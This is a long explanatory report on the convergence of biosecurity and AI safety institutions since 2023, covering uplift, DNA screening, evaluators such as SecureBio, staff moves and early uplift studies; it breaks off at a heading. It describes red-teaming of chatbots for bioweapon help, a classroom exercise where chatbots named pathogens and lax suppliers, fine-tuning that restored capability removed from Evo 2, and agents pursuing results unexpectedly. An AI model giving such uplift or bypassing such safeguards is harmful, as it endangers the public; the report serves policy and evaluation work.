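# How biosecurity and AI safety institutions have merged since 2023, and what each has gained and lost

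## What biosecurity and AI safety were before 2023, and how they met

Biosecurity means measures against the deliberate misuse of biology and, more broadly, against any catastrophic outbreak of disease. AI safety means work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse a system or a system escapes human control. Until 2022 the two fields shared a few donors but otherwise had little to do with each other. Since 2023 they have grown closer. AI companies now test their models for help with biological weapons, biosecurity centres advise governments on AI models, and the heads of AI companies have asked Congress to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA.

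### Biosecurity

The oldest concern in biosecurity is state weapons programmes. Major powers ran them in the twentieth century, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlawed them, but the Soviet Union kept running a huge one. Small groups later became a concern too. Members of the Rajneesh cult poisoned salad bars in the United States in 1984, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted anthrax attacks in 1993, and letters containing anthrax went through the American post in 2001. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, recounts much of this history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) and observes that most attempts by non-state groups failed because obtaining, growing and weaponizing a pathogen is hard. The later debate about AI is largely about whether it will stay hard. Aum Shinrikyo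 had a virologist with a doctorate, but Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, suggests that gaps in his practical knowledge were among the reasons the cult's attempts failed.

Biosafety covers measures against laboratory accidents and other unintended biological harm. Some research raises both biosafety and biosecurity concerns. In 2011, experiments on H5N1 bird flu set off a long dispute because work meant to explain how a virus spreads might also help someone make a worse one. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines dual-use research as research for peaceful purposes whose knowledge, methods or products someone could also use to cause harm. If they could be used this way with little or no modification, the research is usually called "dual-use research of concern".

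By 2022 biosecurity had a treaty, lists of controlled agents and procedures for reviewing risky experiments. It also had synthesis screening, which means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before supplying the material. Screeners look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In the United States such screening was largely voluntary (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a user's own laboratory, complicate screening because no one has to order the finished sequence. General biological defences, which include pathogen surveillance, protective equipment, clean indoor air and fast vaccines, work whatever the origin of an outbreak.

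The United States had little binding biosecurity law before 2023, and it still has little. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that the country had no single overarching biosecurity statute in November 2026. Only the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain agents and toxins, carried enforceable legal penalties.

Most people in biosecurity were virologists, public health researchers, arms-control scholars or biosafety officers. In the United States, a few non-profit groups did much of the policy work. They included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which began in 1998 as a centre for civilian biodefence, NTI|bio, the biological programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Federation of American Scientists, which came to biology from nuclear weapons. In a joint submission, the three groups traced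 the Federation's origin to atomic researchers after Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

Governments paid for part of this work (Canada's foreign ministry helped finance the World Health Organization's framework), but private money also mattered a great deal. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $20.2 million over three years for the Johns Hopkins centre. Leo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, put Open Philanthropy's total support for the centre at more than $40 million by May 2022.

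### AI safety

The characteristic fear in AI safety is loss of control, in which a system acts with growing autonomy and its developers can no longer correct or stop it. At the extreme, people in the field worry that this could threaten all of humanity. The field also always covered misuse by people, but it had no agreed central example of misuse, as biosecurity had with anthrax or smallpox.

Most AI safety specialists were computer scientists working in universities, small non-profits and the companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. They relied on research methods rather than laws, and the field had no treaty and no agency with a list of forbidden things. Red teamers attack a model to find out what harmful behaviour they can draw from it. Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to work out why it behaves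 as it does. Others trained models to follow written principles, and the non-profit Alignment Research Center was developing tests of whether an autonomous system could escape control. The companies paid for much of the work themselves. Philanthropy paid for some of the rest, and it already connected AI safety with biosecurity. The site that carries Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) lists pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced AI as neighbouring programmes under "Global Catastrophic Risks".

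### Uplift, chatbots and biological AI tools

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model, compared with what they could do with other available resources. In an invented example, 30 of 100 volunteers solve a problem with a chatbot and the internet, and 25 of 100 solve it with the internet alone. The uplift is the difference, five percentage points. A chatbot that repeats what any textbook contains can look alarming but provide no uplift.

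Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), however, leave out the comparison. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, they define capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. They do insist that uplift differs between users. A lone novice, an organised group and a state laboratory start with different levels of capability, so a single figure cannot describe the uplift for all of them.

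The risks also depend on the kind of AI. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text. A biological AI tool is trained on biological data to predict or design sequences, proteins or organisms. Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford with Open Philanthropy funding, set out the difference in June 2023. He argued that language models may lower barriers for people who lack training by explaining, planning and troubleshooting. Biological tools may increase the worst harm possible, because they could let skilled people design agents more harmful than those in nature. The combination worried him most, since it could let more people cause that greater harm. He called the risks "still largely speculative".

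Tacit knowledge, the part of laboratory skill that people rarely write down, complicates his account of lowered barriers. Sandbrink thought a chatbot would do little for manual dexterity but might help more with undocumented adjustments to a procedure and with knowledge scattered across several disciplines. That distinction is reasonable, but in 2023 it was a conjecture that only experiments with people in laboratories could settle.

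Chatbots and biological AI tools differ in their controls as well as their risks. A few companies build the leading chatbots, and many of those companies run them on their own servers. They can test a model before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and block abusive users. These measures hold only while the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) private. Many laboratories make biological AI tools, often releasing them as free downloads. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools closely, and 61.5% of those it rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

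Methods for making chatbots refuse harmful requests also work poorly on models whose inputs and outputs are biological sequences, because the sequences may not reveal the user's purpose. Some developers have instead left hazardous data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further.

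AI testing methods were developed mostly for chatbots. In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that very few public methods existed for evaluating the risks of biological models. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) covers a wide range of these models, including protein design tools, genome assembly tools and platforms that run experiments by themselves.

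The boundary may not last either. RAND, the policy research organisation, has warned that agents built on language models may reduce the expertise needed to use biological tools. Synthesis screening is attractive partly for this reason, since somebody still has to turn a design into physical material, whichever model helped with it.

### First contacts, October 2022 to July 2023

On 18 October 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman whose California district included part of Silicon Valley, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about AI and biosecurity. She published the letter a week later. She warned that people could easily redirect drug-discovery models towards designing lethal molecules, according to DataGuidance, a regulatory news service. Researchers had already used such a model earlier that year to generate designs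 for plausible toxic chemicals.

In an earlier letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, Eshoo had complained about the open release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people quickly used to make violent and pornographic pictures. She called such models "dual-use", compared them to nuclear materials and asked the White House to consider export controls. She later raised biology as the gravest instance of this general complaint about releasing models without safeguards. Her biological example was a design tool. ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November 2022, and after that most of the discussion was about chatbots.

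The classroom exercise that did most to bring the two fields together took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) describes how students without scientific training, in a course called "Safeguarding the Future", investigated whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens, outlined how someone might obtain them, and pointed to suppliers unlikely to screen orders. The paper draws the sweeping conclusion that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. It proposes outside testing of models before release, removal of harmful material from training data, and verified screening of all synthetic DNA.

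The exercise could not support that conclusion. Sandbrink pointed out that it had no comparison group searching the internet for the same information, so it could not measure uplift. The students also obtained only written answers and made no biological material. The exercise did show that chatbots of the time would discuss the subject with beginners, and later researchers ran controlled studies to measure how much this helped. The proposals have held up better than the forecast, because two of them, testing and screening, make sense even if any one chatbot provides little uplift.

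Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, raised similar concerns in Senate testimony in March 2023. On 21 July seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a commitment to test their systems for biosecurity and other risks. Four days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made biology central to a Senate hearing on AI regulation (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He told the senators that current systems could fill in some of the harder steps in causing biological harm, "incompletely and unreliably", and that in two to three years they might fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards.

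The forecast rested on a six-month study and on the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) outlines the study, in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning a model that lacked the safeguards of the public version. They found that it sometimes gave accurate, expert-level answers, and that larger models did so more often. On the pace of progress, Amodei estimated that the number of chips in a training run grew two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years and that algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these estimates give roughly six- to twentyfold annual growth in the inputs to a model, but Amodei did not estimate in his testimony how fast a model's usefulness to an attacker grows.

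Anthropic judged that the advantage over internet access alone was probably small at the time and rising, but it listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Neither the classroom exercise nor the testimony therefore rested on a published measurement of uplift. Anthropic also withheld the details as too sensitive, which was defensible but left outsiders unable to check the finding. Senators reacted before better evidence was available, and Reuters reported their response under the headline *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

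Amodei considered biological misuse worth preventing for its own sake, but he also saw work on it as practice for AI safety. He argued that long-term dangers such as loss of control were abstract and hard to make policy for, so it might be best to approach them indirectly, through nearer risks that "serve as practice for them". He proposed mandatory tests for new models and suggested NIST as the overseer. The tests would make national security misuse the top priority, but could also measure whether a system might escape control. Anthropic added that governments were already familiar with national security, and that the same kind of testing should help with problems such as deception by AI systems.

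### Four meanings of convergence

People commonly call what followed a convergence, and the word covers at least four things that can occur separately.

The two fields share an agenda when both name the same danger and make it a high priority. Research programmes, test plans and budgets can show this, but a sentence of concern in a speech is not enough. One good sign is that a company has set a capability threshold for biology, a level of dangerous ability at which it says it will apply stronger safeguards.

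Shared staff are people who move between the fields or hold posts in both. Appointments and job advertisements can show this, such as Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Eshoo is one example, because the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) appointed her a commissioner after she left Congress. Individual cases are weak evidence, though, and experts who advise a company for a few hours have not changed fields.

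The evidence for shared policy instruments is in laws, orders and technical standards that serve both purposes. An early example is Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which covered AI and also dealt with DNA screening. Support from both camps is weaker evidence. Quartz (2026) reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The White House screening policy of November 2026, however, places obligations on DNA suppliers and their customers and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, not necessarily on AI developers.

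A shared institution is a standing body with a mandate, staff and money for both biosecurity and AI safety. The main candidates are the British AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which opened in 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST. Conferences and common donors do not qualify. Open Philanthropy, for example, supported both fields for years through separate programmes without merging them.

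The merger could help both causes, one of them, or neither. Biosecurity gains if attention to AI brings screening laws and money that would not otherwise have come. It loses if effort shifts away from general biological defences, or if exaggerated claims about chatbots damage its experts' credibility. AI safety gains, by Amodei's argument, if practice in dealing with biological misuse has made developers and governments better at keeping control of AI systems.

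## Biosecurity organisations and specialists take up AI

Most of the better-known biosecurity organisations in the United States and Britain now work on AI. Policy centres added it to agendas that already covered laboratories, treaties and DNA orders. SecureBio, an American non-profit, built a programme for testing AI models because AI companies asked for one. Specialists have also changed jobs, some of them to join those companies. These ties raise the question of whether biosecurity experts can judge an industry that employs them, pays for their research or decides which models they may examine.

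### NTI and its forum

NTI|bio, the biology programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), campaigned for years to make DNA screening mandatory. In 2024 it gathered specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning and security policy to plan an international forum, and more than 25 people came to its first meeting that year. The forum is now called the AIxBio Global Forum, after the field's shorthand for the overlap of AI and biology. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, it aims to build a shared understanding of the risks, spread tools and practices that reduce them, and promote national and international rules. It has two working groups, one on biological design tools and the other on risk assessment, testing and forthcoming technology.

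The forum members who chose to be named include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, Brian Tse of the Chinese AI safety group Concordia AI, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. Most of the others come from biosecurity or the life sciences, and several work in Africa, India or China. The forum has no authority over its members, so its influence depends on what it publishes and who signs it.

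Its main public statement, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), has 43 signatories, including Sandbrink. They repeat his argument about lower barriers and greater possible harm, but are bolder about timing than he was in 2023. They think attackers might be able to use AI tools to design a pathogen worse than any in nature "within the next few years" if safeguards do not arrive first. The statement also warns, as an AI safety paper might, that AI agents doing science without careful oversight may pursue results in unexpected ways and so increase biological risks by accident, even without a malicious user.

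The statement's signatories ask governments, companies and funders to develop safeguards, but leave specific recommendations to a separate announcement. Four of them lead or represent AI safety groups: Yoshua Bengio of LawZero, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, and Tse. The many signatories from biology and biosecurity include Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, George Church of Harvard and Kevin Esvelt of MIT. Only one signatory, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, gave a frontier AI company as her affiliation. The statement is therefore good evidence that some prominent people in AI safety accept the biosecurity field's account of the danger, but it is weak evidence about the companies' views.

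The forum also publishes a horizon scan, a survey of coming technical developments, every six months. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) summarises the spring edition, which reported that protein design tools had improved, coding agents had opened computational biology to many more researchers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had launched products for the life sciences. Most usefully, Teran observes that companies increasingly train biological models on private datasets, which could concentrate the strongest capabilities in a few firms and make them harder for outsiders to see. She welcomes a Senate bill to require DNA screening, but relays analysts' doubts that matching orders against lists of known sequences will keep working once AI can design new ones.

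### Other policy centres

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has put much of its AI effort into advising the US government. The centre's *AIxBio* lists thirteen policy documents from November 2023 to October 2025, and eight are responses to federal agencies' calls for comment. The first was testimony by the centre's director on AI in health care. By the end of 2024 the centre had commented on openly released model weights, NIST's draft guidance about misuse and the Department of Energy's AI plans. In early 2026 it published two papers on controlling the biological data that developers use to train AI models.

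The Johns Hopkins centre wants governments to focus first on AI that could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or that could substantially help someone create new pathogens. In both cases it means agents that could start pandemics in people, animals or plants. The centre accepts that other harms need governing too. These two priorities are a sensible way to keep rules away from ordinary research, but an AI company that adopted only them would barely address smaller attacks. They would not cover anything like the anthrax letters of 2001, for example, because anthrax does not spread from person to person.

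RAND came to the subject from defence and public policy research. In 2024 it published a study in which teams planned large-scale biological attacks with and without AI. The following year, RAND and NTI held a workshop for about 25 experts alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, as RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes. RAND's Meselson Center does part of this work, and the center's Sella Nevo is a member of NTI's forum.

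The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, already had staff in both fields but kept them in separate teams. In 2024, its *Our Team* page listed Cassidy Nelson as head of biosecurity policy and Jess Whittlestone as head of AI policy, with policy managers for each subject. Some of its staff now work on the overlap, including Richard Moulange, who gave an interview about AI and biological weapons to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast.

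The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) became involved in AI through its work on screening DNA orders, for which it offers suppliers an open-source tool. Tessa Alexanian spent several years building that tool before moving in November 2026 to Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, to run its DNA security programme. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. They still expect screening to work, but commit to giving it lower priority if technical change makes it less robust than they had hoped. Funders rarely say this publicly about their flagship projects. As far as the three can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

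AI safety organisations sometimes fund the work. On 12 June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together more than 50 people in Washington, including staff of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan and officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. The institute paid for the event and the resulting report, and its AI and national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, wrote one of the three briefing papers.

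Participants complained most about the evidence. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. Several blamed slow progress on responsibilities scattered across agencies and a lack of champions for AI and biosecurity as a joint subject. The Federation of American Scientists later drew up policy options, including a rapid testing capability, stronger DNA screening and risk-based access controls, though participants did not have to endorse them. An institute that campaigns on AI risk had an obvious interest in a finding that AI is changing biological risk. But the report includes sceptical views and warns policymakers against overconfidence in either direction.

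The organisations also share funders and former colleagues. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported both Johns Hopkins and SecureBio. Jaime Yassif managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy before she joined NTI, according to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. She was NTI's vice president for biology until the end of 2025. Her successor, Jake Jordan, had advised two US government research agencies, and NTI said his appointment mattered partly because of advances in AI and the life sciences. Because the organisations have so many ties of this kind, 43 signatures on a statement can't be counted as 43 independent judgements.

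### SecureBio and the business of testing models

SecureBio depends on AI companies more directly than the policy centres do. It has one group that works on detecting outbreaks and another that measures what AI models can do in biology. Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, recounts in a note attached to Seth Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that the AI group began as an improvised response to frontier AI companies that wanted to understand their own models. Mueller met Donoughe, a biologist who studied how cells signal and form tissues, in February 2024 and soon put him in charge of the group.

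The group's first major product was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about problems that arise in virus experiments, many with photographs or microscope images. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading AI companies support, paid for it. The forum also gave Nemesys Insights a grant for a test about bacterial threats, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. It has made both kinds of test available across the industry, and regulators and academic researchers can also use the Virology Capabilities Test.

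SecureBio's newer tests give AI agents tasks. One tests whether they can complete separate technical steps in computational and laboratory work. Another tests whether a general-purpose model can operate specialised biological AI tools. SecureBio reserves that test for independent assessments and does not license it openly. Mueller says that all the frontier AI companies and all the major government AI agencies now work with the group.

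In its review of 2025, SecureBio reported a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, and licence fees from AI companies that use its tests. Earlier, Open Philanthropy had recommended $4 million over three years for general support, $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's project for spotting new pathogens, and $18,550 for an online dashboard of AI models' scores in biology. The European Commission has since hired SecureBio for three years to supply biological tests and check their quality, with partners that include the AI governance organisations SaferAI and GovAI. A paid contract with set tasks ties the two fields together more firmly than a conference does, though only for the contract's term.

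### Specialists who changed jobs

Nobody appears to publish a count of biosecurity specialists who have gone to work on AI. The only evidence is individual biographies, which show that some have made the move but not how common it is.

Anjali Gopal moved from biosecurity research to Anthropic, where she was working by 2025. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile, *Ms Anjali Gopal*, describes her as a research scientist at MIT who had previously worked on finding new pathogens in wastewater and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, on disinfecting protective equipment for reuse. In 2024 she co-wrote two papers that appear in SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks*, one about measuring and removing hazardous knowledge in AI models and the other advising NIST. Sandbrink has advised the UK Cabinet Office and Google DeepMind, according to the European Leadership Network, a security think tank.

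Anastasia Lambrou moved from biosecurity to CAISI, a government AI body. She had investigated disease outbreaks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, advised the White House on preventing pandemics and worked for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Institute for Progress' *Anastasia Lambrou* lists her as the current head of chemical and biological work at CAISI. She is also a fellow of the institute, a Washington think tank.

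Jasper Götting, who succeeded Donoughe at SecureBio, trained as a virologist and then studied far-UVC, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Far-UVC is a form of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. It is a general biological defence, so his move is a small example of talent passing from such defences to AI testing. Bhuvana Sudarshan did research for the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving and now models threats from AI and biology at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to GovAI's *Bhuvana Sudarshan*.

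Former officials have joined RAND. Stephanie Guerra worked on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Aspen Security Forum's *Stephanie Guerra* lists her as a senior research resident at RAND. Byron Cohen advised the White House pandemic office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, before becoming an AI and biosecurity researcher at RAND. AI may not be why either of them left government, since officials often leave when administrations change and often join think tanks.

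Some biosecurity specialists take on additional roles without leaving their old one. Jassi Pannu is a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and sits on the board of Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. She has also served as an expert for Google, the Frontier Model Forum and the Biodefense Commission, according to Biohub's *Jassi Pannu*. People like her can carry knowledge between the fields without biosecurity losing a full-time specialist, although they have more relationships to disclose.

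Moves from AI to biosecurity are harder to find. Donoughe left SecureBio's AI group for RAND, where he will work on emergency readiness, including for major disruptions from AI. That brings him closer to traditional preparedness, but he started as a cell biologist and remains an adviser to SecureBio. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a clearer case. He left the company for the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of it. In 2026 the foundation gave SecureBio's detection group $17.2 million to expand its early warning system for outbreaks.

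Google DeepMind has also started working on biological defence. Its *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) treats AI as both a possible source of biological risk and an important tool against outbreaks. The company told Axios that it had built more than 15 partnerships in a year with governments, biosecurity organisations and researchers (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). The programme covers pathogen surveillance, vaccine design and outbreak response, areas that biosecurity groups had long struggled to fund. The programme also gives more of these groups a reason to stay on good terms with Google.

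Other specialists write about AI without taking a job in it. Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's senior biosecurity official, belongs to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which reviews American defences against biological threats and now also makes recommendations on AI. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) proposes a method from his old job, which is to agree in advance on the signal that will trigger action. In 2023 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had chosen sustained spread between people as its signal and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

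He wants governments to set similar triggers for AI and decide in advance how to respond to each. The first would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert, and he wants it paired with independent testing of AI models before release. The second would be an attempt to order an AI-generated sequence of concern or run it through an automated laboratory, for which he wants tools that can trace a design to its source. The third would be proof that AI had substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, for which he wants wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question would not be a trigger by itself.

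Panjabi's triggers are a real contribution from biosecurity. AI companies have also written thresholds, but his triggers cover events in the world as well as test scores, and governments would share the duty to respond. However, some of these events would become visible only when an attacker was already well advanced, and two of his three remedies would take years to build if work began only after the trigger.

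### What employers gain

Job advertisements show most plainly what AI companies want from biosecurity. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* lists at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The specialist would make the final assessment of biological risk before the company rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses in its models. OpenAI's *Biosecurity Policy Manager* is open to people from public health, biodefence, DNA screening and laboratory oversight, who would develop lasting rules for scientific risks. Few computer scientists could do either job well, because most would not know which information an attacker lacks and which is already in textbooks.

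Anthropic also wants access to governments. Its *National Security Policy Lead, Biotech* (2026) advertised for someone to lead its dealings on biology with the US federal government and its allies. A fuller listing required ten years of policy experience and a top-secret security clearance, and offered between $295,000 and $345,000 a year. Much of what governments know about hostile weapons programmes is classified, so a company without cleared staff has to guess at part of the threat. The employee would also devise ways for AI to strengthen American and allied biotechnology. Many health officials both warn about a technology and promote it, but Anthropic has a commercial stake in the promotion.

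Gains in credibility are harder to measure. A company's claim that its model is safe enough to release sounds more convincing if former biodefence officials took part in the decision. The added credibility is partly deserved, since such people can find faults that others miss. But it is misleading if the company overruled them, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it did.

The companies have also begun to act together. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Biosecurity Manager* describes a job helping member firms reach common views on threats, danger thresholds, tests and safeguards. Biosecurity specialists could influence the whole industry through such a post, but they would be working towards a consensus among companies, which tends to exclude whatever the most reluctant member will not accept.

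### Staff, independence and criticism

Pay gives specialists a strong reason to leave biosecurity organisations. Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, found that OpenAI was offering more than $460,000 plus shares for a research lead on chemical and biological risk. Mueller praised SecureBio's scientists for having "resisted the temptation" to join a biotechnology or AI company for the money, which suggests that they are familiar with that temptation. This evidence is anecdotal, and it does not show how many people left other biosecurity organisations or whether those organisations replaced them.

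The available counts show that a few departures would be enough to hurt work on the most severe biological risks. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, Chris Bakerlee, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that about 160 people worldwide work full-time on preventing biological catastrophes that could threaten humanity's existence. If ten of them took jobs elsewhere, the group would lose about 6% of its staff. These 160 people are a small part of biosecurity as a whole. Bakerlee compares the figure with more than 200 organisations in AI safety, but a count of people and a count of organisations can't show the relative size of the two fields.

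*Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* gives an even lower figure for general biological defences, saying that potentially fewer than 30 people work specifically on measures such as protective equipment, clean air and broad pathogen detection. The fellowship, a new training scheme, planned to take at least 20 participants. Its organisers were recruiting, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, and neither they nor Bakerlee explain whom they counted. Training may be adding to the imbalance. *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* identifies a handful of programmes that teach AI and biology together, but only one field-building group devoted exclusively to biosecurity, in Cambridge.

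Biosecurity does not lose every specialist who moves into AI. Lambrou still works on biological threats for the US government, and Götting's group tests for biological misuse full time. The loss is clearest when a specialist stops work that nobody else will take over, as might happen in far-UVC research or the security of benchtop synthesizers.

Independence is a problem even for specialists who stay at biosecurity organisations. SecureBio evaluates models from companies that sometimes pay for the evaluation, and its well-known virology test was built with money from those companies' joint forum. Under its published rules, SecureBio refuses any payment that depends on the results, discloses who paid, and chooses its own methods. A developer may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report but may not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions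 private so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the questions it has shared.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behaviour, has a stricter rule about gifts. Its *Our norms* allows fees for evaluations but no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations whose models Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million might comply with the wording of such a rule, because the foundation is legally separate from the company and the money may go only to SecureBio's detection group. But the money fits the rule's purpose badly, because the foundation and the company have almost identical boards.

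SecureBio's conduct so far counts in its favour. In April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, its AI group published criticism of the biological safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had paid for the evaluation behind it too. But one case cannot rule out that SecureBio's evaluators will gradually soften their criticism, which would be hard to detect, even for them.

The worry for the policy centres is that working with AI companies will soften their tone. When OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology in 2025 and applied stronger safeguards, an article in NTI's *Risky Business* called the classification a "significant step". The praise was reasonable, because the company had accepted extra restrictions on its own product. But an organisation that needs companies to attend its forum and share information is less free to criticise them harshly.

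Access to models probably matters more than money. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer decides how long the test lasts and whether the evaluator sees a version without safety filters. SecureBio asks for such versions and promises to say publicly when its access was inadequate. A developer that dislikes the result can choose another evaluator next time. No conflict-of-interest policy at SecureBio can prevent that, but a law requiring companies to give qualified evaluators access could.

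## Measuring how much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

Companies and governments ask evaluators such as SecureBio whether a new AI model makes a biological attack more likely. Nobody can measure that directly, because attacks are too rare to provide useful statistics and no one can run an experiment that ends in one. Researchers instead measure something easier, such as a score on a virology exam or a novice's success at a laboratory task, and infer the risk from it, though the inference is usually less sound than the measurement.

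### From a test score to a change in risk

A model's high score on hard virology questions means a higher risk of attack only if several other things are also true. The model has to give the same help to a member of the public, whose requests pass through the company's safeguards. The user has to ask good questions and notice wrong answers. The help has to go beyond what search engines, textbooks and videos offer. The benefit has to carry over from written tasks to laboratory work, and to finding premises, equipment and materials without attracting attention. Finally, a lack of such help has to be what was stopping someone who wanted to do harm.

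An example with invented numbers shows why the later steps matter. If 100 people a year try to make a weapon, 5% of them succeed at the laboratory work and 1% of those complete everything else, there will be one attack every 20 years on average. If AI doubles the laboratory success rate to 10% and changes nothing else, there will be one every ten years. If AI also doubles the number of people who try, there will be one every five years. But if AI helps only with a stage at which hardly anyone was failing, the risk barely changes, even if the model scores highly on exams. The best studies so far measure only the laboratory success rate, and they measure it for volunteers working with harmless materials.

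Researchers use four kinds of study. Question benchmarks test a model alone against an answer key. In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model for hours and judge its answers. Planning exercises compare people with and without AI on written work, and laboratory trials make the same comparison on physical work. Laboratory trials cost far more than benchmarks, so there are many benchmark scores and very few laboratory results. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures across kinds of study. They want evaluators to take separate measurements of information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

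### The planning exercises of 2024

Early in 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a study with the comparison group that the MIT classroom exercise had lacked.

In RAND's exercise, teams planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts then scored how workable each plan was. RAND found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI. However, it compared only about a dozen teams, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

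OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4, its best model at the time. Graders used a ten-point scale to mark the accuracy of their answers to questions about creating a biological threat. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Chan and colleagues describe the result as a mild uplift at most. OpenAI meant the study as a step towards an early-warning system that would flag a dangerous model before release.

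Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023 and graded written text. A plan that a judge rates highly may still fail in a laboratory.

### Question benchmarks

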